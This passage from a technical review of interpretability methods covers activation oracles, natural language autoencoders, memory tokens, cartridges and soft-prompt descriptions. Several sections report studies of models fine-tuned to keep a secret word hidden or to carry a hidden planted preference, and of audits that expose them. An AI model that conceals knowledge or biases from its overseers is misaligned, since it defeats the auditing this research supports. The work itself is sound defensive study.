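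Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained such a reader for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 38% for patching, but the same model did equally well when given only the text. The comparison with patching also favours the reader, which received the hidden states of all the tokens, while patching used just one.

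Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. They combined the LatentQA conversations with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and with a task that needs no labels, in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the hidden states it is given. They call the resulting readers activation oracles. After the second layer of the oracle, they add each vector v to the hidden state h of a placeholder:

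h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The double bars denote a vector's length. The formula gives every inserted vector the same length as the hidden state it joins, so vectors from different sources need no separate tuning. This would help with soft prompts, whose vectors can differ in length from ordinary ones.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on hidden states from unmodified models, but tested them on fine-tuned ones. In one test, a model had learned to give clues to a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. In another, a model had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle had to state, for instance, a person's favourite food from the hidden states of a sentence containing only the name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5,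 compared with about 5% for untrained open models. These scores are low, but the answers were not in the text the models had processed, which is also true of whatever a soft prompt has learned.

To use an oracle on a soft prompt, one could run the host model on the vectors, save the hidden states and ask the oracle what the system prompt tells the model to do. The LatentQA conversations contain questions of this kind about written system prompts. The main uncertainty is whether an oracle can interpret the hidden states of an ordinary soft prompt. When a researcher examined such states in Gemma with a sparse autoencoder, they looked very unlike those of text. A possible workaround is to compute an ordinary question's hidden states with and without the soft prompt in front, and give the oracle the difference. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles could identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning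 from the difference between its hidden states and the original model's, even though they had not been trained on such differences.

Oracles often guess when they have little evidence because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, their training never taught them to express uncertainty. An oracle can also take its answer from the wording of the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on the LatentQA data, simple changes in phrasing moved scores by up to 10%. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to prevent this by having a reader reconstruct a text from the hidden state without seeing the question, then having a separate model answer from that text. A soft prompt has no original text to reconstruct, so the reader would have to learn to produce an equivalent instruction.

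*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can look good by recovering the words around a hidden state and answering from those. A soft prompt has no words to recover, so soft prompts could be useful for evaluating oracles.

### Reconstructing the vector from its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do without correct answers for most of the training. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both starting as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector R(z). The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors,

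L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning to write texts from which the reconstructor can recover h, while the reconstructor learns to recover h more accurately. The idea is that a text must contain much of the information in h to make this recovery possible.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense, and some early runs began to produce garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts, and they penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. They measure progress by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 if it is perfect. Training on the summaries alone brings this score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement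 learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method has been used on much larger models than those in the soft-prompt experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, Opus was about to complete a rhyme, and the description of its hidden state mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's hidden state. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had some connection to what the model was going to do.

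However, the descriptions contained many false claims about the source text, and the rate of false claims hardly changed during training. One description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that was not in the passage. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

A description that allows good reconstruction of a hidden state may still tell a reader little about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. His descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at determining the properties of the same hidden states. However, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*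 (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model usually guessed traits such as a writer's native language more accurately from the descriptions than from the essay itself. At least some of the descriptions therefore bring out information that is hard to get from the essay.

This approach is attractive for soft prompts because it needs no task descriptions, so it would not teach a reader to repeat the official task. It might also work on vectors somewhat unlike those the reader was trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that readers trained for one model work almost as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of it.

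But the reward would need to change. Sedov and colleagues found that soft prompts trained from different starting points can end up far apart and work equally well. A description that let a reconstructor recover the exact numbers would have to encode these accidental differences, which mean nothing to a person. It would make more sense to reward descriptions that make the host model behave as it does with the soft prompt. SALVE already scores candidates in a similar way, and a reader trained on that score could learn to produce good candidates without a long search.

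The compute needed for training is another obstacle. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 90 hours on the newer H200.

### What a reader can learn to ignore

Training makes the model's descriptions more fluent partly by teaching it what descriptions usually look like. When a vector is unclear, the model can give a typical description instead, as the general translator may have done with SST-5. Kongsomjit and colleagues could test this by giving the translator random vectors, or soft prompts trained on shuffled labels, and checking whether it still describes specific tasks.

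Training can also teach a reader to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to each keep one of five words secret. They then trained activation oracles on the copies' hidden states, expecting each oracle to specialize in its own model's secret.

Oracles were worst at recovering a secret when they were trained on a model with that same secret. In the clearest case, where the models gave clues but avoided the word, these oracles recovered it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen model. Simple classifiers could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to say it. The gap between the oracles was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were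 harder for all the oracles to read.

Traces of the secret word were probably present throughout an oracle's training, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore them. A soft-prompt translator could fail in the same way. If all its training prompts cause the model to behave in some shared way, such as ignoring the end of a long text, no training description mentions that behavior and nothing trains the translator to report it. Varying the training prompts would help only with behaviors that the experimenters thought to vary and describe.

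### Whether a trained copy is still the host model

These methods differ in how closely the reader matches the host model. Pepper and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged and add a few thousand numbers at the input, so the same model uses and describes the vector. The translators, oracles and autoencoders are modified copies of the host model, which keeps its original weights and still can't produce the descriptions.

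The translator is a copy of the host model, lightly modified by an adapter. This matters for the claim that a model can describe its own soft prompts, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what a soft prompt does, provided the description is true. The translator's success shows that the vectors contain information about the task and that the modified copy can put it into words. The host may use that same information when it performs the task, or the adapter may have found a pattern in the vectors that doesn't affect the host's behaviour.

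Some evidence suggests that starting from the host model helps. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained their own internal computations better than other models could. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model with 8 billion parameters to read the hidden states of their Llama model. It scored 20% or less on all six kinds of factual question, while the Llama reader scored between 41% and 84%. But hidden states from one model are in an unfamiliar format for another, so the Ministral reader may have scored lower because it needed more training, rather than because it lacked self-knowledge.

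Kongsomjit and colleagues trained their translator starting from the host model because, they say, it can already decode its own soft prompts. They didn't test whether the choice of starting model made a difference. One could train a second translator from a different model of the same size, on the same pairs of soft prompts and descriptions. If it did equally well after enough training, the first translator's results would be weak evidence about the host model's ability to describe its own soft prompts.

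## Reading memory tokens back into text

Memory tokens are easier to check than soft prompts, because anyone who kept the source text can compare it with what the host model writes. The comparison can still mislead, because the model can guess missing words and a token can hold information that wasn't in the text.

### How the In-Context Autoencoder makes its memory slots

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, turn a text of up to 512 tokens into 128 vectors, which they call memory slots:

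1. Add 128 memory tokens to the end of the text. Their embeddings come from training and are the same for every text.
2. Run the whole sequence through the encoder, a copy of the host model with a LoRA adapter. The memory tokens come last, so their hidden states can draw on the entire text.
3. Keep the final hidden states of the memory tokens, which are the memory slots, and discard everything else.
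4. Give the slots to the original, unmodified host model in place of embeddings, followed by a question or by a marker that calls for the text.

Training changes only the adapter and a few embeddings, which together have about 1% as many parameters as the host. The encoder first learns to produce slots that let the host reproduce or continue a text. It then learns from 240,000 examples, each with a text, a request and a good response. Because the host stays frozen, the slots have to take a form it can already use. They work much like a soft prompt, except that the encoder produces them in one pass rather than through thousands of steps of gradient descent.

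### Gist tokens and compressed caches

Other designs store the memory inside the model's layers. At each layer, a model computes two more vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token, then combines information from the values using those weights. It saves the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

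*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) introduced *gist tokens*, a few extra tokens placed after a prompt. Later tokens can attend to the gist tokens but not to the prompt, so information from the prompt can reach them only through the gist tokens' keys and values. This requires retraining the model, so the model that reads gist tokens is no longer the original one.

*500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) again uses a frozen host and an encoder with an adapter, but it passes the host the memory tokens' keys and values from every layer. A single memory token therefore carries far more numbers than one slot of the autoencoder.

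These designs are a few years old, but their main ideas are still in use in 2026. LatentPress, like the autoencoder, feeds memory tokens to a frozen model at the input. *VisCo* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the keys and values of memory tokens to compress images. The cartridge, a design from 2025, needs no encoder. As *Cartridges++* (2026) explains, the frozen model first generates conversations about parts of a document. Gradient descent then adjusts a small set of keys and values until the model, given only these, predicts the conversations almost as it did with the document in its context. A cartridge is in effect a soft prompt at every layer, trained to stand in for one document.

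Gou (2026) notes in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, a survey of such methods, that precomputed caches are tied to a particular model version. After a model update, the owner would have to rebuild them, and any reader trained to describe them might also need retraining.

### Reproducing, answering and describing

One can ask a host model to reproduce the compressed text, to answer questions about it, or to describe what the memory holds. *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025) writes out the training losses for reproduction and question answering. For a memory M, a text C, a question Q and an answer A, they are

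reproduction: −log P(C | M)

answering: −log P(A | M, Q).

Description has no matching training loss. A summary comes close, but it covers only the text, while a description of the memory would also have to cover which parts of the text survived compression and what else the memory contains. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), another survey, calls this kind of compression "opaque".

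A host that can reproduce a text from memory tokens may not be able to describe the memory if asked in words. In the In-Context Autoencoder, the marker that triggers reproduction is a trained vector, so the host never has to follow a written request. A person can't compile a dictionary of memory tokens either, even when they come from a fixed set. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, compress texts into codes from a learned vocabulary and find that the same code can turn into different words in different contexts.

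### How much text comes back

Ge and colleagues tested how well a 7-billion-parameter Llama model could reproduce text from memory tokens. Reproduction was almost perfect for texts of up to about 300 tokens. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences, was still above 98 out of 100, but the first mistake typically came about 60% of the way through the text.

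Many mistakes are hard to spot without the original. In one restored abstract, "The results prove" became "The experimental evidence proves", which means nearly the same. Later in the same sentence, a comparison between a method and fine-tuning became a claim that the method "behaves like us to the same extent".

The host model could be filling gaps with likely words, so Ge and colleagues also compressed unpredictable texts. The reconstructions had a BLEU score of 99.3 for normal texts of 512 tokens, 3.5 for texts in which they had replaced every token with the next one in the vocabulary list, and 0.2 for random tokens. They compare this result with human memory, which also does better on meaningful material.

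Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) show in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that vectors can hold far more than 512 random tokens per 128 vectors, although the previous result might suggest they can't hold even that many. Instead of using an encoder, they train one input vector for each text by gradient descent until the frozen model predicts the text from that vector. They count a text as reproduced if the model gets more than 99% of the tokens right. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

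| Text | Longest text reproduced (tokens) | Correct tokens gained through the vector | Reduction in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction from after October 2024 | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The model can't have memorised the fan fiction, which appeared after the model's release, and it did no better on the books, which it had probably seen. Even in recent text, it can guess some tokens from grammar and context. The third column shows that the vector accounts for only about 1,100 of the 1,568 tokens for the books and the fan fiction. Random words remove most of that help, and the model still reproduced 792 tokens.

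The reduction in loss is similar for all three kinds of text, so the limit seems to be a fixed amount of information per vector, and predictable text uses less of it per word. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers could in theory specify about 3,860 tokens, so the 1,094 tokens gained on the books are 28% of the maximum.

Even Pythia-160M, which is much smaller than any Llama model, reproduced 65 tokens of random words from one vector. The autoencoder's failure on random text therefore probably comes from its encoder, which was trained on ordinary text and may not store other kinds of text in the slots. The failure matters for passwords, account numbers and unusual names, which are close to random.

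Kuratov and colleagues obtained the figure of 1,568 tokens while giving the model the correct preceding words at every step, so one mistake could not lead to others, as it might when the model generates freely. They also trained each vector to produce a single text, and they write that the vector's meaning and its value for other tasks remain unclear. A model that can reproduce a text from a vector may be unable to answer questions about that text.

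### Answering questions from a few tokens

Li, Su and Collier tested question answering on scientific abstracts from after January 2024. The host model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, has a knowledge cutoff of March 2023. It had an F1 score of 55.9 when given the full text and an instruction to extract the answer. It scored 40.8 with the abstracts compressed into 16 tokens, 38.3 with 4 tokens, and 29.7 with one token. The In-Context Autoencoder scored 20.5 with one token.

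On an older set of questions about relations between entities, a single token kept 88% of the full-text score, compared with 53% on the new abstracts. The older questions may be easier, or the model may already have known some of the answers. The comparison covers only the autoencoder and the full text, so it doesn't show how many answers needed the memory.

Reproducing a text and answering questions about it can also bring out different parts of the same memory. In a mathematical example from Li and colleagues, four tokens hold an abstract about "logarithmic de Rham-Witt sheaves". The model wrote "complexes" instead of "sheaves" when reproducing the phrase, but used the right word when answering a question. The question doesn't mention "sheaves", so the word may have come from the memory, although a model that has read enough mathematics might produce the phrase anyway. Li and colleagues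 make a similar point about the word "complexes", which the model got wrong in the reproduction and right in the answer, but this is weaker evidence because the question contains the word.

### What the source text cannot reveal

Results for 500xCompressor suggest that memory tokens can also hold information from training, which even a perfect copy of the source text would leave out. Given the full abstract and a question but no instruction, the model gave exactly the expected answer only 0.04% of the time, because it had not been told to copy a short phrase. With 16 memory tokens in place of the abstract, and still no instruction, it did so 14.0% of the time, slightly more often than with the full abstract and an instruction (13.7%). The encoder had been trained on questions of this kind, and Li and colleagues write that the compressed tokens carry the task instruction as well as the details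 of the text. Comparing a reproduction with the abstract would not reveal that instruction, because it isn't in the abstract.

The addition here was harmless, but a memory could also carry a preference or a habit. Moving the memory to another model is one way to look for such additions. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) does this with ordinary caches. It copies them between a fine-tuned model and its base model and checks whether a trained behaviour, such as always answering in German, moves with them.

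Failure to reproduce something doesn't prove that it is gone either, as the "sheaves" example hints. This matters for private data. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) warns that cartridges may retain sensitive information in a form that is hard to audit or remove, and that it is unclear how much of it someone could extract.

### How gist compression fails

A description of memory tokens is easier to judge if we know what compression tends to lose. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) studies models that compress long texts into gist tokens one segment at a time, and identifies three failure patterns.

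The model does worse near the edges of segments, a pattern called "lost by the boundary". *UniGist* (2025) later found that the loss is highest at the start of each segment, where the model has no uncompressed text nearby. It attributes this to training in segments, because most words depend little on earlier segments, so they give the model little practice using compressed text.

In the "lost if surprise" pattern, which matters most for auditing, the model tends to keep details that fit a text's main theme and lose unexpected ones when memory is short. A description based on such a memory could get the theme right but omit the one odd sentence an auditor needs to see.

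In "lost along the way", a long piece of information is spread across several gist tokens. The model may recover the beginning but not the rest, so a quotation that starts correctly can end with made-up text.

Short prompts can lose details too. In the original gist-token experiments, a model that had to choose from a list of news categories answered "Culture" when the category was "Arts & Culture".

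*Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lack of space isn't the only cause. With Gemma 2 2B, gist tokens worked well for instructions of about 20 tokens, even at tenfold compression. On longer texts, the model did worse than with the full text even when it had one gist token for every token of text, and on two of the six datasets it did little better than with no text at all. Averaging neighbouring tokens' internal states usually worked better. Petrov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a delay, because information from one layer has to pass through the gist tokens first and so reaches the question a layer later than it normally would.

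However good the design, a memory that is too small must cause errors. Colaco and Lahjouji derive a lower bound on the error rate from information theory. If the answer Y to a question Q is uncertain by H(Y|Q) bits, the memory holds B bits, and there are N possible answers, then

P(error) ≥ [H(Y|Q) − B − 1] / log₂ N,

provided that B is less than the question requires. Suppose a text contains one of 1,024 equally likely codes, which takes 10 bits to specify, and the memory holds only 4 bits. The model must then get the code wrong at least half the time. In practice the margin is tighter still, because a compressor that doesn't know the question has to divide its space among everything someone might ask.

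### The missing experiment

No published study appears to patch memory tokens into a target prompt and ask for a description. Zheng and colleagues come closest, with captions that a 2-billion-parameter model wrote from a single memory token holding an image. Anyone can check these captions against the images, but they are only examples. *Latent Introspection* (2026) asks about the cache more directly. It adds a vector for a concept to the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation, removes it, and then asks the model whether anyone inserted a concept. The text of the first exchange is fixed, so the model has to rely on what is stored in the cache. This tests whether the model can detect a change to its cache, which is easier than describing a whole memory.

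Memory slots would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. Barez and colleagues point out that patching can push a model's hidden states outside their usual range, but training the encoder to produce slots for the frozen host reduces this problem. Memory slots also enter at the input, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a layer and could put them into a sentence such as "The notes ___ are about". Compressed caches would be harder, because the experimenter would have to replace the keys and values of several placeholders at every layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues leave patching several tokens or layers at once to future work.

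The texts should be newer than the host model and include a few deliberately added, unexpected details, such as an off-theme sentence and a random code. For each memory, the host would reproduce the text, answer questions about it and describe it. The experimenter would check every claim in the description against the text, and compare the results with those for descriptions written from the full text and from the memory of a different text. The host should also describe what is missing from the memory. If it describes the memory as containing the code but can neither reproduce the code nor answer a question about it, that claim is probably a guess.

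Some memories should also carry something that is not in the text. For example, the experimenter could train an encoder whose memories make the host answer in capital letters. If the model then mentioned capital letters in a description written in ordinary lower case, that would be strong evidence that it can report on the memory itself. If single descriptions proved unreliable, the experimenter could use the search method of Hu and colleagues, with the host's answers from the memory as the data.

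### Learning a small cache to expose a hidden bias

A learned cache can also make a model easier to audit. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) start with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that has a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. They created the preference by training the effect of a system prompt into the weights using unrelated data. They chose a stage of training at which the preference appears when the model is asked about animals or brands, but not elsewhere. An auditor who doesn't know the topic would have to guess the right question to find it.

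They then attach a 16-token cartridge to the original, unbiased model and train the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary instructions to imitate the suspect model, minimising the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions. Two AI agents, Petri and AuditBench Investigator, each interview the resulting model in 30 separate sessions. The table shows how often the agents identified the preference, with two larger kinds of imitation for comparison.

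| Model under audit | Owl: Petri | Owl: AuditBench | Fanta: Petri | Fanta: AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Original model with cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Original model with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Fully retrained copy | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

Talaei and colleagues attribute the advantage to the cartridge's small size. Compared with the original, the suspect model consistently favours certain words, and it also differs in many small ways that help hide this preference on unrelated topics. A small cartridge has room only for the consistent difference, so the preference shows up everywhere. In support, they find that the eight strongest components of the difference contain 86% of the owl preference but only 51% of the total change. Among cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, the preference was strongest at 16, as the explanation predicts.

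Planting the preference with a prompt probably helped as well. A cartridge influences a model through the same keys and values as a prompt does, so it is well suited to recovering a prompt's effect. The result doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, since Petri still succeeded in 29 of 30 sessions when the prompt was a 272-token description that never named the owl. But Talaei and colleagues expect the method to be weaker for biases that come from poisoned data or direct edits to the weights. Petri's success rate was also lower on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the cartridge raised it from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

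The auditor needs the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Petri also had instructions to look for preferences of this kind. The headline results don't cover how often such an audit reports a preference in a clean model, which one would want to know before relying on it.

The agents found the preferences by questioning the model with the cartridge attached. Talaei and colleagues did not ask the model what the cartridge contains. Hu and colleagues, working with soft prompts, asked the model to repeat the system prompt. The same request would be easy to try with a cartridge.

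## Whether the words come from the vector or from the model's own knowledge

If a model with a cartridge answered that request, it would still be unclear where its words came from. They may have come from the vector. They may also have come from the target prompt, as in the task about Shakespeare and Marlowe, or from what the model learned in training, as when it added Diana's humanitarian work to a description of her name.

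A true description can come from any of these sources or a mixture of them. A soft prompt may suggest only the words "positive" and "negative", and a model that has seen thousands of sentiment tasks can write the rest of the description itself.

The less likely a model is to write a description without the vector, the more information the vector must supply. If that probability is p, the vector must supply about log₂(1/p) bits to make the description nearly certain. For example, if a model continuing a list of classification tasks would write "sentiment" once in eight attempts without the vector, three bits are enough. If it would name five particular kinds of medicine once in a million attempts, the vector must supply about 20 bits.

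### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues did the most thorough study of this problem, using hidden states of ordinary text. They found that a trained reader did no better than the same Llama model given only the text. The table shows the share of correct answers for six kinds of fact, each about something mentioned in the text.

| Fact | Text only | Trained reader | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
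| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country a dish comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

With an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, the text alone did best, at 0.68 compared with 0.61 for the trained reader and 0.27 for patching. Patching came last even though a correct answer from any target layer counted, as it did in the original experiments.

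The trained Llama reader beat the text-only model on both questions about athletes. But the answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens, and Li and colleagues point out that this penalises a model that answers at length.

The reader model must have got at least the name of the country from the hidden states, because it was never given the text. But it could have supplied the currency from its own knowledge, and this kind of test can't show whether it did.

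### Recovering the text first

This explanation only works if the hidden states contain enough of the text. To check, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstruction.

With the hidden states of all tokens, this again averaged 0.64. With the hidden state of a single token, the reconstructions were worse, and the average was about 0.31 with the better of two reconstruction models. Patching averaged 0.38 with its many attempts, but only about 0.10 when limited to one source layer and one target layer.

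A trained reader could therefore recover the text internally and answer from that. The experiment shows that this is possible, but not that the reader does it.

### When the reader and the target model know different things

Li and colleagues then gave the two models different knowledge. They trained the target model, whose hidden states the reader receives, on biographies and interviews of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a country and a favourite food. The reader was not trained on any text about these people.

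In the first version of the data, the attributes fit the names, so that a name suggests a likely country. In the second, the experimenters shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the people and the attributes came from a fantasy world. The scores for naming a person's country were:

| Version | Text only | Trained reader | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
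| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fantasy attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reader's score fell from 0.72 to almost nothing in the second row, where the name no longer gave the country away. Its answers about the shuffled people also matched the original attributes more often than the attributes the target model had learned. On the fantasy data, neither method got any answers right on the six attributes, although Li and colleagues had confirmed that the target model had learned the facts.

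Patching did somewhat better on two shuffled attributes, with 0.24 for favourite sport and 0.27 for favourite board game. Li and colleagues think this is luck, because patching had many attempts and there are few likely sports and games.

They also tried the reverse, training the reader on fantasy facts about a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. When the target model had also been trained on these facts, the trained reader averaged 0.24 and patching 0.35 over the six attributes. When the target was an ordinary Llama model that had not, the averages were 0.27 and 0.37. A method that reported only the target model's knowledge would have scored zero there. With so few possible answers, some correct answers were probably due to chance, but the reader could produce them only because it had learned the fantasy vocabulary itself.

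The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, which had much broader training, recovered some facts about fictional people, so the zero scores on fantasy facts do not show a limit shared by all readers. Some knowledge can therefore be read from hidden states, but a test can show this only if it rules out guessing.

### Purple broccoli

A model's prior knowledge can also override information that the vector does contain. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short sentence about a purple broccoli, then patched the hidden states of "broccoli" into the question "The color of x is green or purple?" The models often answered "green".

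The experiment used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The main test uses nouns for which a model clearly prefers one colour when it has no context, and the source sentence always gives the other colour. On average over the four models, about 37% of answers named the colour in the sentence, which is below the 50% expected from choosing between the two colours at random. This score was 18.84% lower on average than for nouns without such a preference.

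Li and colleagues warn that the wording of the target prompt can heavily influence the output. In the broccoli experiment, the average fell from 37% to 12% when the prompt gave the colours of a few other objects and left the last colour for the model to complete. Part of the drop occurred because the prompt no longer limited the model to two options.

To correct the bias, Gong and colleagues run the question a second time without the patch, writing the word "broccoli" where the placeholder stood. This shows what the model would say from belief alone. They then combine the two runs. If s(y) is the model's raw score for the next word y in the patched run and s₀(y) its score in the unpatched run, the corrected score is

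(1 + α) · s(y) − α · s₀(y),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that the patched run scores "green" at 3.0 and "purple" at 2.6, while the unpatched run scores them at 4.0 and 1.0. With α = 1, "green" gets 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 and "purple" gets 5.2 − 1.0 = 4.2, so the answer changes to "purple". The patch had made "purple" much more likely, though not likely enough to win.

The correction raised the average to about 63% with the two options in the prompt and about 60% without them. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score with two options rose from 23.4% to 56.4%.

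The right answer in this test is always the less familiar colour, so a method that only avoided the familiar one would get a perfect score whenever the prompt offers just two colours. The results from prompts without the two options are more convincing, because the model had to produce the colour itself. To test whether the correction goes too far, one could patch in an ordinary green broccoli and check that the corrected answer is still "green".

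Another remedy is to stop relying on the probability of the generated text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) has the model propose concepts, computes a vector for each, and ranks them by how well these vectors match the original hidden state, so a familiar phrase has no advantage in the ranking. In tests on 2,400 sentences with five models, the right concept was in the top ten 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on the version of the method. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the figure was at least 80%, so many of the failures occurred because the model hadn't proposed it. However, the proposals draw on the source text, which a soft prompt doesn't have.

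### What carries over to soft prompts

The lack of a source text also rules out one explanation Li and colleagues raise, because there is no original wording to recover.

The model can still guess the task from a few cues. Training makes a soft prompt favour the labels of its task, and those labels often reveal the task. When they don't, wrong details can show that the model is guessing. Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator, for example, got the labels right but added plot holes to its description of the task. The labels probably came from the vectors and the plot holes from somewhere else. If the guess had been right, nobody could have told which parts of the description came from the vectors.

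The experiments with invented people are harder to transfer to soft prompts, because when the host model describes its own soft prompt, the reader and the target are the same model and have the same knowledge. But a soft prompt can be trained to do something the model wouldn't expect, which would also test whether the description comes from the vectors. For example, it could be trained on film reviews with the labels swapped, so that the model calls good reviews "negative". If a description mentions the swap, that information must have come from the vectors. A description of ordinary sentiment classification would get the task backwards, but it would be fluent and would score full marks on InSPEcT's Class Rate because it contains both labels.

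### A soft-prompt study with a no-vector control

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (September 2026) measured how much a soft prompt adds to its own description. The task was to find objects in pictures using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. The study used 20 datasets, from aerial photographs to medical images, each with ten annotated training examples. Each soft prompt had one to three vectors, placed between the image and the question, that started as copies of the embedding of a space character.

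Asking the model directly what the vectors meant didn't work, because it usually took them for the nearest word, which was the space they had started from. Gemma similarly offered synonyms of the starting word for Hewitt and colleagues' neologisms. Asking with an image and a detection query, as in training, also failed, because the vectors led the model to list detections instead of explaining anything.

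The experimenters therefore asked the model about the objects rather than the vectors. With the soft prompt in place, the model described the objects it had to detect in each training image. The experimenters then removed the soft prompt and had the model condense these descriptions into one instruction. They gave the model this instruction in place of the soft prompt, which makes this a plug-in test. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with no soft prompt at any stage. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the predicted boxes match the true ones.

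| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Names and hand-written instructions | 11.3 |
| Description made without the vectors | 12.2 |
| Description made with the vectors | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

Having the model describe the images and summarise the result produced 1.4 points of the 1.7-point improvement from 10.8 to 12.5. Without the control, one might credit the whole improvement to the soft prompt.

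The remaining 0.3 points are an average over 10 datasets where the vectors improved the description, by 1.9 points on average, and 10 where they made it worse, by 1.4. Even if every gain were 1.9 and every loss 1.4, the standard error of the average would be about 0.4, which is more than the difference. The scores also come from single training runs, and repeated runs differed by 20% to 28%. The study suggests that the vectors help where the model is weak, since the gains were largest for aerial images (4.1 points) and documents (2.6). This is plausible, but showing it would require repeated runs.

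The vectors may still contain something worth describing. The soft prompt scored more than 2 points above its description, although the 14.7 is slightly inflated because the experimenters used the test data to choose the better of two positions for each prompt. With a fixed position, the average was 14.2. In a small arithmetic experiment from the same study, the model couldn't describe a soft prompt presented alone, but it could do so reliably, and often exactly, when the question kept the context from training. This agrees with the finding that vectors trained inside a sentence are easier to describe.

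### How often a model notices an inserted vector

A description can be a report on the vector only if the vector's presence changes what the model writes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called concept injection to test whether a model can also recognise that someone has inserted a vector.

Lindsey made a vector for each word much as Pepper and colleagues made their topic vectors. He then told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the test trials, he added the vector to the hidden states at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. The model succeeded only if it gave a coherent answer, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

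The last condition excludes models that find out by reading their own output. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then said that something was odd. The soft prompt that Gemma described in Spanish raised the same problem.

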